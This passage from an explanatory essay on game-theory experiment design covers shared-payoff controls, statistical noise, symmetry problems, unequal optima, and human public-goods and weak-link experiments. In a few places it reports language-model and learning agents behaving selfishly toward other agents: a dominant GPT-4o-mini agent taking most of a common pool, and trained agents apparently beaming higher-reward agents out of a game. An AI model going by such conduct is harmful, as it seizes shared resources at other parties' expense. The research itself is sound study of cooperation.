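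That advice may have taught the agents how to cooperate as well as making them willing to. When the prompt asked for a high total over many rounds but gave no such hints, the agents changed their play slowly, and the results depended on their random opening moves. A shared-payoff control would not have revealed a lack of skill here, because agents in it don't need to win a partner's trust, deter exploitation, bargain over unequal shares or detect cheats.

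Language models appear to be weak at these skills. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between such agents and finds particular gaps in scenarios that call for persuasion and norm enforcement. Two well-meaning agents could therefore have a large conflict shortfall because neither can persuade the other to accept a fair deal. One way to test for this would be to give the herders an accurate record of who overgrazed, which supplies a skill without changing any payoff.

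### Noise, ceilings and negative shortfalls

A difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two independent averages as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Suppose the herders' control score of 70 has a standard error of 4 and their original score of 40 has a standard error of 3. The 30-point difference then has a standard error of 5 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 40 points. The conflict shortfall could be anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent.

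Any error in C also affects both shortfalls, in opposite directions, because C appears in them with opposite signs. If the true control score is 62, the coordination shortfall rises to 47.5 per cent and the conflict shortfall falls to 27.5 per cent. Control runs that score low by chance therefore make the agents look both less skilled and less affected by conflict.

Running both versions on the same maps with the same starting positions usually helps, because a barren pasture lowers both scores. For paired scores with correlation r, Miller's formula becomes

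standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the herders' standard error from 5 to 3.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise that comes from choosing particular test questions from the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Either pairing the questions or averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. An experimenter with a pair of games should likewise use the same maps in both versions and play each map several times.

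In a long game, reusing a random seed only partly matches the two runs, because the same random numbers may determine different events once the agents act differently. If the agents learn, all the episodes played by one trained group also depend on the same training run, so a thousand episodes from each of five groups may provide little more information than five independent observations. Miller recommends treating related observations as clusters, and finds that ignoring the clusters made the standard error on one reading test three times too small.

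If the control is so easy that every model gets nearly full marks, any skill that only the harder original game requires is counted in the conflict shortfall, and more runs will not fix this. In *GT-HarmBench*, the models' average score was 100 per cent in the scenarios without conflict, 80 per cent in coordination games and 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas. Qwen3 30B scored 96, 50 and 13 per cent respectively. Its shortfall in the dilemmas would be 83 points measured against the conflict-free scenarios and 37 points measured against the coordination games. These scenarios are not matched pairs, but they show how much the shortfall depends on the baseline.

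The opposite problem occurs when scores are close to zero. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 5.8 per cent of the possible tasks in Yadav and colleagues' environment. If a model did equally badly in a version with real conflict, its conflict shortfall would be zero, but only because it could not do the work in either version.

A conflict shortfall can also be negative, when the agents do better with the conflict than without it. This may be noise, but it can also happen in theory. Imagine ten households that split the cost of an internet line at 1,000 a year, when another line would cost 50. A selfish household pays 100 now and would pay 50 by switching alone, so it switches, and the others soon follow. If the households pool all their costs, a household that switches alone raises the total bill from 1,000 to 1,050, because the others still need the old line. Unless they can arrange to switch together,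 they may all keep the old line.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) analyse this effect in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. They have each player minimise a mix of their own losses and the group's, but still judge outcomes by the group's original losses. In one class of games, players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower as more people use them. The total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum when players are selfish, and up to 3 times when they are fully altruistic. Over the same range, the upper bound on the total delay in the best equilibrium falls from twice the minimum to the minimum itself. Sharing thus makes the ideal outcome stable, but it can make worse outcomes stable too. However, when each player picks one resource from the same set, the worst equilibrium in which nobody randomises improves with altruism.

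An experimenter should report a negative shortfall rather than round it up to zero. If it is further below zero than chance would explain, the control has introduced a difficulty of its own, and the coordination shortfall overstates how much the agents lost through poor coordination in the original game.

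## When does the control pose a different problem from the original?

Sharing payoffs keeps a game's moves the same but can add or remove coordination problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, the effect depends on the combined payoff of a lone defector (T) and a lone cooperator (S). If each player receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 2R when both cooperate, 2P when both defect, and T + S when only one defects.

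| Original T, R, P, S | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | One cooperates and the other defects |

The first row shows the dilemma converted earlier. Here 2R > T + S > 2P, so cooperation is dominant and players don't need to guess what their partners will do. Agents who fall short in this control have misread the payoffs or want something else, so their score doesn't measure how well they coordinate.

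With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, a lone cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium in the control, where both players want the highest total, and a player should cooperate only if the partner is more than 25 per cent likely to do so. In the original game, defection is best for a selfish player whatever the partner does. Two players who defect in both versions earn a total of 6 in each, so their conflict shortfall is zero. Their whole loss then looks like poor coordination, although selfish players would have defected in the original however well they coordinated.

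With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the best outcome needs one cooperator and one defector. Two identical agents who cannot communicate have no way to settle who does which. If each cooperates with probability q, the expected total is

6q² + 14q(1 − q) + 2(1 − q)² = 2 + 10q − 6q²

An identical pair can score at most 6.17, at q = 5/6. Measured against a ceiling of 7 and a floor of 2, even this best score counts as a coordination shortfall of 17 per cent.

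Changing one payoff can move a game from one row of the table to another. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues use two prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in the temptation payoff (100 or 500). The two players' total payoff from mutual cooperation is 0 in both games, but when one defects and the other cooperates, their total is −200 with the lower temptation and 200 with the higher. Some definitions of a social dilemma exclude the game with the higher temptation. For example, in *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) require 2R to exceed T + S, but still allow T + S to be less than 2P.

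### Identical players and doubtful ones

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives a cleaner example of the trouble identical agents have. Two self-driving taxis must take one group of people home and another to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis run the same program and nothing distinguishes their situations, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which yields 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because when the other tosses a coin, both groups are equally good choices.

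Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If symmetric players in a common-payoff game all use the same strategy, and no small change they all make together would raise the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing strategy alone. Agents that learn a single shared policy can therefore get stuck on coin-tossing.

The best symmetric play may also never reach the best outcome. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot tried for the larger reward by choosing *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise, they would succeed only 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose *a*.

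An experimenter can fix this by giving the agents something to tell them apart, such as a number or a starting position, in both versions of the game. One program can then contain the rule "the taxi nearer the office goes to work". If the agents must stay identical, the best symmetric score is a fairer ceiling than the best score overall.

Sharing has a different effect on stag hunts, where the players already agree about the best outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a game in which joint hunting pays 2 and foraging always pays 1. If a lone hunter loses 4, a selfish player should hunt only when the partner is more than 83 per cent likely to hunt. If both players receive the mean payoff, the threshold falls to 42 per cent, because the forager now bears half of the lone hunter's loss. Peysakhovich and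 Lerer prove that the more players care about each other's rewards, the wider the range of starting beliefs from which learners end up hunting together.

This makes sharing payoffs a poor control for distrust. The hunters in the original game failed because of doubt, but the control makes doubt matter less, so the resulting improvement is counted in their conflict shortfall. Changing the size of the common payoffs does not help, because in a symmetric two-move game where both players always receive the same amount, the better of two matching equilibria never requires more than 50 per cent confidence in the partner. To isolate distrust, an experimenter can instead keep the original payoffs and let one player see the other's move before choosing.

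Sharing payoffs does not remove every stag-hunt problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer also study a "weak-link" game, in which five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. Each player's payoff is a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus an amount that rises with their own effort. Any level that all five choose is an equilibrium, even if they share their payoffs, because a player who raises their effort alone reduces the total payoff without raising the group's minimum. In their experiments with this game, performance sometimes failed to improve even when many of the players were made to care about the others.

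In cost-sharing games like the internet-line example, the worst equilibrium can become much worse when players care about the group's cost. Chen and colleagues show that with n selfish players, the worst equilibrium can cost up to n times the minimum. The limit rises to 2n if players give the group's cost half the weight in their decisions, and there is no limit if they care only about the group's cost.

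### When the best outcome is unequal

A group's highest joint payoff may require some members to work for nothing. The Cournot game that Yao and colleagues gave to language models becomes an example as soon as the firms differ slightly. A firm's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between its valuation of a unit and the total output. With valuations of 15 and 14.5, the possibilities include these:

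| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish equilibrium | 26.7 | 21.8 | 48.5 |
| Best equal outputs | 28.1 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Highest joint profit | 56.3 | 0 | 56.3 |

The highest joint profit requires the second firm to close. In a shared-payoff control it would close willingly, because it receives half of what the first firm makes. In the original it would give up 21.8 and get nothing in return. Two firms that agree on equal outputs are both better off than in the selfish equilibrium, and most people would call them cooperative. Yet they would have a conflict shortfall of 24 per cent if they reached 56.3 in the control and the selfish equilibrium is the floor.

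Yao and colleagues' agents behaved in this even-handed way when their valuations differed a little, but switched abruptly to selfish best replies as the gap widened. A conflict shortfall in such a game therefore includes some loss from fairness when the gap is small and some from selfishness when it is large.

The same problem arises in simulated worlds. In Clean Up, a team that shares its apples may do best if some agents always clean the river and others always eat, because nobody wastes time walking between the river and the apples. In the original game, a fair-minded agent would refuse to clean all the time. Demir and colleagues modified Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. Each apple was worth 1.5 points to five of the agents and 0.5 to the other five. If the agents who get 1.5 points per apple can pick the whole sustainable crop,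 the total is highest when they take all of it. Dividing the apples equally would reduce the total by a third.

Demir and colleagues also trained agents with an inequality penalty, which lowered an agent's reward when its recent rewards differed from those of the others. The lower-reward agents fell behind however they behaved, and the resulting penalties led them to stop moving. When a related method rewarded agents for receiving about as much as the rest of the group, the lower-reward agents appeared to target the higher-reward ones with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game. An experimenter who compared joint payoffs would attribute any resulting loss to conflict, even though neither response was simple greed.

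They fixed this by measuring each agent's recent earnings on a scale from the lowest to the highest that agent had experienced, before comparing agents with each other. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Mutual cooperation brings sentences of one and six years, but the prisoners do equally well on this scale because each is two-thirds of the way from their worst outcome to their best. With this and other changes, the agents cooperated more in the unequal games.

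Adding up such rescaled payoffs would also stop a control from favouring agents with larger payoffs, but it changes what counts as a good joint result, so both the control and the original would need the new scoring. It would be less drastic to keep the original payoffs and calculate a second ceiling, the highest joint payoff that leaves nobody worse off than in the selfish equilibrium. For the two firms this ceiling is 54.7, and the pair with equal outputs comes within about 0.3 of it. The experimenter could also let players compensate each other in the original game, as the hot-dog vendors did.

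Whichever ceiling they choose, experimenters should record what each agent would have earned under the original rules, because a shared-payoff control gives every agent the same payout however they divide the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports how evenly four language-model agents shared a common pool. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, every model scored at least 0.978 when the four agents had the same powers. In the most unequal of three settings with a dominant agent, equality fell by an average of 20.5 per cent. The fall was 4.2 per cent for o3 and 44.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, whose dominant agent took 95.5 per cent of the remaining pool.

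Taking turns can make unequal outcomes fair, but a shared-payoff control removes the need to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) study agents who compete for a jar of honey. An agent who reaches the jar alone gets the full prize, several who arrive together get a small share each, and if everyone arrives at once, nobody gets anything. To play fairly and efficiently, the agents must take turns reaching the jar alone. If they shared all the honey, the same agent could fetch it every time, which is much easier to arrange.

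Average payoffs can be fair even when agents fail to take turns. The learning agents in this game often scored above 0.9 for fairness, but on one measure of turn-taking they did 34 to 74 per cent worse than agents who moved at random. A control could require the same timing by giving the common reward only when the winner has not won recently. With ten agents, for example, it might give the reward only if the winner had won none of the previous nine rounds.

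### Information in the reward

Sharing rewards can give agents information that they lacked in the original game. In Clean Up, an agent at the river may be unable to see the orchard, and in the original game it can't learn anything about the apples from its own rewards. If the agents share their rewards, it can infer from a steady flow of points that the orchard is productive and that the river is probably clean enough.

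*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) deals with planning for teams whose members see different things. It assumes that agents do not observe their immediate rewards, because rewards could reveal something about the true state of the world that is missing from the agents' observations. Rewards can also reveal information about other players. In the negotiation over books, hats and balls, a player who receives the sum of both scores can subtract their own to find their partner's. If the same pair negotiated repeatedly with the same values, each could gradually work out how much the other's items were worth to them.

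Such information can greatly affect cooperation. In groups of more than two, Yao and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when they could see what each of the others did. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically and did not reach the efficient outcomes, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people competed for the better of two rewards. The pairs took turns much more often when they could watch each other approach the rewards than when they chose simultaneously.

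Sharing rewards can also hide information. An agent that receives only the group's mean may struggle to work out whose action produced the reward (the credit assignment problem). If the agents read their scores during play, as language models usually do, the simplest fix is to show them the same numbers in both versions. Each agent could see its own original payoff and the group's total, and the versions would differ only in which number counts as the agent's score. Alternatively, the experimenter could withhold all scores until the end. For learning agents that use rewards in training but do not observe them during play, the extra information can affect only what they learn.

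### Skills that only conflict requires

The hardest part of cooperating in a mixed-motive game may be starting. Helbing and colleagues asked pairs of people to choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. A driver alone on the freeway earned 300 points while the other lost 100. If both took the freeway they earned nothing, and if both took the side road they lost 200 each. The freeway is the dominant choice in a single round, but two drivers who take turns on it average 100 points each per round.

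Pairs often discovered this, but slowly. In an example that Helbing and colleagues present as representative, steady alternation began only after about 220 of 300 rounds. One driver first had to lose 100 points so that the other gained 300, and hope that the other would later do the same. Helbing and colleagues conclude that a willingness to explore and suitable punishments both matter for establishing alternation. If the drivers shared their payoffs, the first trip on the side road would earn each of them 100 points, and the same driver could take it every day.

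The language models in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game went through a similar process. Two identical firms began at the selfish equilibrium, each producing 5 units and earning 25. One then cut its output to 4, which lowered its profit to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other firm cut its output too a round later, and by the fifth round each was producing 3.75 units and earning 28.1.

The researchers then forced one firm to raise its output to 5.625. The other retaliated by producing 5, and returned to 3.75 once the first firm had made a large cut in its output. Near the end of the game, the firms began to defect again. With shared payoffs, they would only have needed to produce a total of 7.5 units. They would have had no reason to make a costly first offer, to punish anyone or to treat the last round differently.

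A perfect score in the control is not evidence of such skills. To test them, an experimenter can keep the original payoffs and pair the agent with a scripted partner that returns favours and punishes exploitation. If the game is long enough, even a selfish agent does best by cooperating with this partner for most of it. An agent that scored perfectly in the control but does badly with this partner, despite trying to maximise its own payoff, probably lacks skill at reciprocity. Similarly, an experimenter can add enforceable agreements to the original game to test whether the agents' main difficulty was making credible promises.

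### When the control is too easy

Simple strategies can solve complicated games. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 shared-reward scenarios in which learning agents must act on incomplete information. They compared agents that could remember earlier observations with agents that could react only to the current one. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 16 scenarios, although the trained agents' actions depended on past events in all 37.

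They also tested whether one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions. It helped in one of five layouts in the original version of Overcooked, a cooking game, and in nine of eleven in a version designed to hide information from teammates. An experimenter can test a control in a similar way by removing from the agents an ability that it supposedly requires. If agents without memory, or without any view of their partners, score just as well, the control does not measure that ability.

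The results of these tests depend on the agents as well as the game. Agents with memory had no significant advantage in Hanabi, a card game known for its hidden information, apparently because the learning methods failed to use the memory.

A prisoner's dilemma in which sharing makes cooperation dominant is an extreme case. An agent that always cooperates out of habit gets a perfect score in the control without reading the payoffs. To detect such an agent, an experimenter can change only the payoffs that Candogan and colleagues call nonstrategic. For example, in the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the experimenter can subtract 4 from a player's payoff whenever the partner cooperates. This leaves the gain from defecting unchanged, but cooperation no longer helps anyone. An agent that still cooperates is making a mistake, whether it is selfish or generous.

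The experimenter can add a coordination problem by having each player choose a colour as well as a move. If the colours match, the players receive the usual payoffs for their moves, and if not, both receive nothing. The payoff for a mismatch should be no higher than the worst payoff in the table, or a player who expects exploitation will try to mismatch. The colours do not affect which move is better, so defection is still dominant in the original game and cooperation is still dominant in the shared-payoff version. More colours make the task harder for players who have no convention for choosing one. Identical agents that do not randomise will always match, so for them the rule should require different colours, and they will need some way to break the symmetry.

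If colours are added only to the control, the original becomes the easier game to coordinate in, and the conflict shortfall comes out too small. If they are added to both versions, the results no longer describe the original game and are not comparable with earlier studies of it. The colours also shrink the effect of conflict on scores. Without them, a pair earns 6 points by cooperating in the control and 2 by defecting in the original. If the pair matches colours 80 per cent of the time, it earns 4.8 and 1.6, so the difference falls from 4 points to 3.2. Dividing both scores by the matching rate recovers the original difference if the players match equally often in both versions. A pilot study can help researchers choose a number of colours that keeps the control scores away from both zero and the maximum.

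### Checks before collecting data

The original freeway game has only one equilibrium, in which both drivers take the freeway. In the control, where the drivers share the mean payoff, there are two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver takes the side road and the other takes the freeway, so the drivers have to settle who takes which road.

With the best symmetric play, identical drivers who cannot communicate each take the freeway with probability 3/4 and average 25 points. They could earn 100 in different roles, so a low control score might only mean that they had no way to decide who takes which role. Drivers who toss fair coins average zero, which is also what selfish drivers earn in equilibrium, so a score of zero in the original would not show whether the drivers played randomly or selfishly.

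The experimenter should also compare what agents can observe in the two versions. With two drivers, sharing payoffs reveals nothing new, because each can work out the other's choice from their own payoff in either version. In a larger game, the comparison means listing everything an agent sees at each step, including its reward, and checking what the agent could infer in one version but not the other.

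The last check is to run a scripted player that plays optimally. Two scripts that alternate between the roads should average 100 points each in both versions. In a simulated world, where nobody can list every strategy, the experimenter can also approximate the full game with a few scripts, such as always cleaning, always eating or taking turns. The results can fill in a small payoff table for each version.

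The scripts should use only what the real agents can observe, since otherwise they may set a ceiling that no agent could reach. If the same moves and random events produce different joint payoffs in the two versions when both are scored by the original rules, the conversion has changed something besides the rewards.

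## What have games with aligned interests shown about people?

In ordinary public goods games, most people contribute something even though it costs them money. They may be generous, but nobody can contribute less than nothing, so contributing by mistake also looks like generosity. Economists have therefore run versions with aligned payoffs, in which both selfish and generous players should contribute everything, and contributing less by mistake looks like stinginess.

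### Spite in Japan, Canada and China

*The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) compared the two versions with Japanese students. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) repeated the experiment in Shanghai and printed the choices of 56 students from each country. Students played in groups of seven, without talking to one another, for ten periods at a low return and ten at a high one. In each period, a student had ten units to keep or contribute. Each contributed unit paid every player, including the contributor, 0.7 times the value of a kept unit at the low return and about 1.43 times (1/0.7) at the high return.

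The Chinese students looked up their earnings in a printed table. If the other six players contributed everything, the seventh player's choice had these effects, in points:

| Seventh player's choice | Low return: own earnings | Low return: each other player | High return: own earnings | High return: each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute all ten units | 1,470 | 1,470 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
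| Keep all ten units | 1,560 | 1,260 | 1,149 | 1,029 |

A player who keeps everything gains 90 points at the low return and loses 51 at the high return. These differences are the same whatever the others contribute.

Saijo and Nakamura found that students contributed less than the full amount even when the return was high enough that contributing raised their own earnings. This shortfall was at least as large as the amount students contributed when contributing did not raise their earnings. Saijo and Nakamura attribute the shortfall to spite, with some students caring more about their rank in the group than about their earnings. At the high return, a student who keeps all ten units gives up 51 points but lowers the earnings of each of the others by 171, and so finishes 120 points ahead of them.

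Carelessness could produce some of the same pattern. With the point values above, players lost 9 points for each unit they contributed at the low return, but only about 5 for each unit they kept at the high return. Players who pay little attention to small losses would therefore deviate further from the choice that earns them the most at the high return, even if they wished no one harm.

Spite has not turned up everywhere. According to Saijo and colleagues, Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman (2001) used the same design in Canada and did not find it. The Chinese students contributed more than the Japanese students in both versions:

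| Average contribution, out of ten units | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, low return first | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Japan, high return first | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| China, low return first | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| China, high return first | 3.6 | 7.4 |

About two in five Japanese students, but only one in five Chinese students, averaged less than four units at the low return and no more than six at the high return, as a spiteful player might. Questionnaires showed that more than half of the Chinese students had noticed the conflict between earning more and finishing ahead, but had chosen to maximise their earnings.

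We can convert these averages into shortfalls because, under the low-return rules, every contributed unit adds the same amount to the joint payoff. If zero contribution is the floor, the percentage of units contributed equals the percentage of the joint-payoff range attained. Averaged over both orders, the conflict shortfall is 47 per cent in Japan and 44 per cent in China, and the coordination shortfall is 33 per cent and 18 per cent respectively. Most of the difference between the countries is therefore in the coordination shortfall, even though this control requires no coordination. We would mistake whatever made the Japanese students contribute less in both versions for a lack of skill.

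Students in both countries also contributed at least 1.5 units more at the high return if they had played the low return first, but order made no significant difference at the low return. In Japan, the measured coordination shortfall in the high-return control would have been 42 per cent if everyone had played it first and 25 per cent if everyone had played it second. Experimenters should therefore have half the groups play each version first, or use different people for the two versions.

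The national comparison is less secure than it would be if the 280 choices in each condition were independent. Saijo and colleagues treat them as independent in their main tests, but the choices came from four groups whose members saw the group's total after every period. The four Japanese groups that played the low return first averaged 5.0, 6.7, 9.2 and 9.4 units at the high return, so one unusual group could noticeably change the result.

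Saijo and colleagues also report that, at the high return, Japanese students who contributed little gave less when the others had just given more, which they interpret as spite. But their regression identifies low contributors by the same contributions it is meant to explain, which builds in a negative relationship. The corresponding estimates for Chinese students were slightly larger but not statistically significant.

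### Mistakes or motives?

Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) questioned whether contributions in economic games reveal generosity at all. They aligned players' interests by changing the payoffs so that each player would earn most by contributing everything. Contributions rose but did not reach 100 per cent, and neither selfishness nor generosity explains why anyone held back. The researchers conclude that people resist extreme choices, which prevents both complete cooperation and complete defection. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* reproduces their abstract.

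Their participants also still saw their group mates as competitors, so rivalry may have contributed to the shortfall. Resistance to extremes does not fully explain the results from Japan and China either, because alone it should keep people about equally far from both ends of the scale. Japanese students averaged 2.0 units above zero at the low return and 3.3 below full contribution at the high return. For Chinese students, the distances were 3.8 and 1.8. Something else seems to have lowered contributions in Japan or raised them in China.

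According to a first-person PsyPost account of similar research, players were just as likely to make mistakes when helping the group also paid them. The account argues that people are not much motivated by how their choices in these games affect others.

In the groups that started with the high return, average contributions fell between the first and tenth periods, from 7.0 to 6.5 units in Japan and from 8.1 to 7.3 in China. If the students were merely confused, we might expect them to have improved with practice. They may have found it hard to learn from experience, because contributing another unit added only 5 points to a player's earnings, while another unit from anyone else added 17. But they didn't need to learn by trial and error, because in every row of the printed table, earnings rose with the player's own contribution.

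The way an experimenter presents payoffs can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Isolating and identifying motivations* (Kumakawa, Saijo and Yamato, 2011), two players received 24 units each. Selfish players would contribute a total of 8 units in equilibrium, while a total of 32 would be best for the pair. Some players had to add what they earned from the common fund to what they earned from the units they kept. Others had a grid showing their total earnings for every combination of choices.

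Players with the grid contributed about as much as selfish players would, while those without it contributed significantly more. Kumakawa and colleagues conclude that much apparent cooperation may result from how the game is presented. But they note that the grid hides the fact that the players are jointly producing something, so it may have drawn attention away from cooperation as well as reducing mistakes. An experimenter should therefore present payoffs in the same way in the original game and the control.

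### Computers as partners

In an aligned-payoff version, people still play with each other but have no financial conflict. When they play with computers instead, contributing still loses them money, but there is nobody to help, compete with or treat fairly.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used this control with 616 participants in Switzerland. Each participant had 20 units, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each of the four group members. Before meeting real partners, participants played one round with computers. The researchers told them that the computers would choose at random and that their own decision would not affect anyone else's earnings.

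Even so, 82 per cent of participants contributed, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their units. The average was about 47 per cent in the first round with people. Subtracting the first average from the second would leave only about 6 percentage points to attribute to generosity, fairness and other social motives. That estimate may be too low, because some participants may have treated the computers like people out of habit, even though they understood the payoffs.

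The participants then played nine rounds with the same three people. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in groups whose members saw only their own earnings, but only from 47 to 29 per cent in groups that saw only what others had contributed. Contributions also fell faster when participants saw both earnings and contributions than when they saw contributions alone, although anyone who understood the game could have calculated their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that people were mostly learning that contributing did not pay, not retaliating against selfish partners.

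Contributions to computers also fell when the participants played with them again, and fell most among those who had seen their earnings. This favours learning over the alternative explanation that seeing their earnings made players who already understood the game care more about money.

When asked about their motives, 54 per cent of respondents said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 28 per cent to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 per cent to put the group's earnings first, and 6 per cent to make more than the others. If these answers are honest, spite was rare in this sample.

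Experimenters can also hide the game from participants, as in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022). Participants earned money according to the rules of a public goods game, but they did not know the rules, and their partners were virtual players that chose at random. Any consistent change in their contributions therefore had to come from trial and error. According to the PsyPost account, people in black-box groups behaved the same way as people who had instructions and knew they were playing with one another.

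Other researchers disagree about how much confusion explains. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compared a standard game with one where players had limited information. It found that simple learning could not reproduce the changes in contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. It also found that confusion does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are. Kumakawa and colleagues cite an intermediate estimate by Andreoni (1995), who studied the excess contributions in ordinary public goods games and attributed about half to mistakes and half to social preferences.

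In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) modified and repeated an earlier experiment with computer partners. Participants had to answer a quiz about the game's incentives correctly before starting. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one study and 4 per cent in another still misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) object that 74 per cent of participants in the second study still failed the comprehension question from the earlier experiment.

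The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximise their own earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25 per cent of their participants correctly answered no. Someone may know how to calculate the earnings from any set of choices without noticing that contributing nothing is always best. Wang and colleagues say in the title of their *Reply to Strømland et al.* that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. Minimising confusion is sound advice for a control game too, but Strømland and colleagues' objection suggests that a quiz alone may not be enough.

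Combining the two controls would separate these explanations better than either alone. The table shows how much players with different motives should contribute, assuming they don't care about a computer's earnings or about beating it.

| Main influence | Contributing loses money, with people | Contributing loses money, with computers | Contributing makes money, with people | Contributing makes money, with computers |
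|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | Nothing | Nothing | Everything | Everything |
| Generosity | Some or all | Nothing | Everything | Everything |
| Rivalry | Nothing | Nothing | Little or nothing | Everything |
| Mistakes or dislike of extremes | Some | Some | Some | Some |

When contributing makes players money, those who hold back with people but not with computers are probably acting out of rivalry. Those who hold back equally with both are probably making mistakes or avoiding extreme choices.

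Another way to test for rivalry is to share all earnings equally, so that nobody can finish ahead. In the Japanese and Chinese game at the high return, a player whose partners all contributed everything would then earn 1,200 points by contributing everything and 1,046 by keeping everything. But the player would lose 154 points by keeping everything, compared with 51 without sharing, so equal sharing might also discourage careless mistakes. To keep the loss at 51 points, the experimenter would have to lower the return on each contributed unit from 1.43 to 0.57.

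### Wanting the same outcome without reaching it

Players in these aligned public goods games have no reason to hold back even if they distrust their partners, but distrust matters when success depends on what the partners choose. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people play a weak-link game with effort levels from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level in the group, minus 10 cents times their own level. Everyone would earn $1.30 if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1.

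Every player earned the maximum of $1.30 if everyone chose 7, so all the players agreed on the best outcome. Yet within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every large group was 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all of them choose 7. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 is independently 95 per cent likely to choose 7, the chance that they all do is 49 per cent. With one partner, it would be 95 per cent. Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7.

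*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) describes a game that combines this kind of risk with some conflict of interest. The 606 student participants played in pairs, in matches of three rounds. At the start of each round, a player could pay 15 points to raise the value of a team task for both players for the rest of the match. After seeing each other's decisions, both players chose between the team task and an individual task. The team task initially paid each player 87 points if both chose it. The individual task always paid 73, and someone who chose the team task alone got 17. Without any investment, the team task was therefore worth choosing only if a player thought their partner was more than 80 per cent likely to choose it.

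Players chose the team task 86 per cent of the time and invested 65 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of matches were fully efficient. The game is not a pure test of coordination, because both players benefited from an investment but only the investor gave up points for it. The amount each investment added to the value of the team task varied between matches. If an investment adds 14 points in the last round and both players choose the team task, the investor loses 1 point and the partner gains 14, so investing helps the pair but not the investor. If it adds 16 points, the investor also gains 1 point, and investing is best for both.

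When a slightly larger benefit made investing profitable for a selfish player, the investment rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 12 at neighbouring steps where the increase did not change a selfish player's best choice. Conflicting interests therefore seem to explain some of the failure to invest. An experimenter who wants something closer to a common-interest control could use only benefits of 16 points or more. Investing is then profitable in every round for players who expect to work together, although distrust could still stop them from investing.

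Gill and colleagues also tested which players did well. When a pair's average score on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes was one standard deviation higher, its chance of full efficiency rose by about 5 percentage points. Participants had also played seven simpler stag hunts before the main experiment. A one-standard-deviation increase in their tendency to choose the stag in those games raised the chance of full efficiency by 7 points. Abstract reasoning ability had only weak effects on behaviour. Success in this game therefore seems to depend partly on understanding other people and being willing to rely on them.

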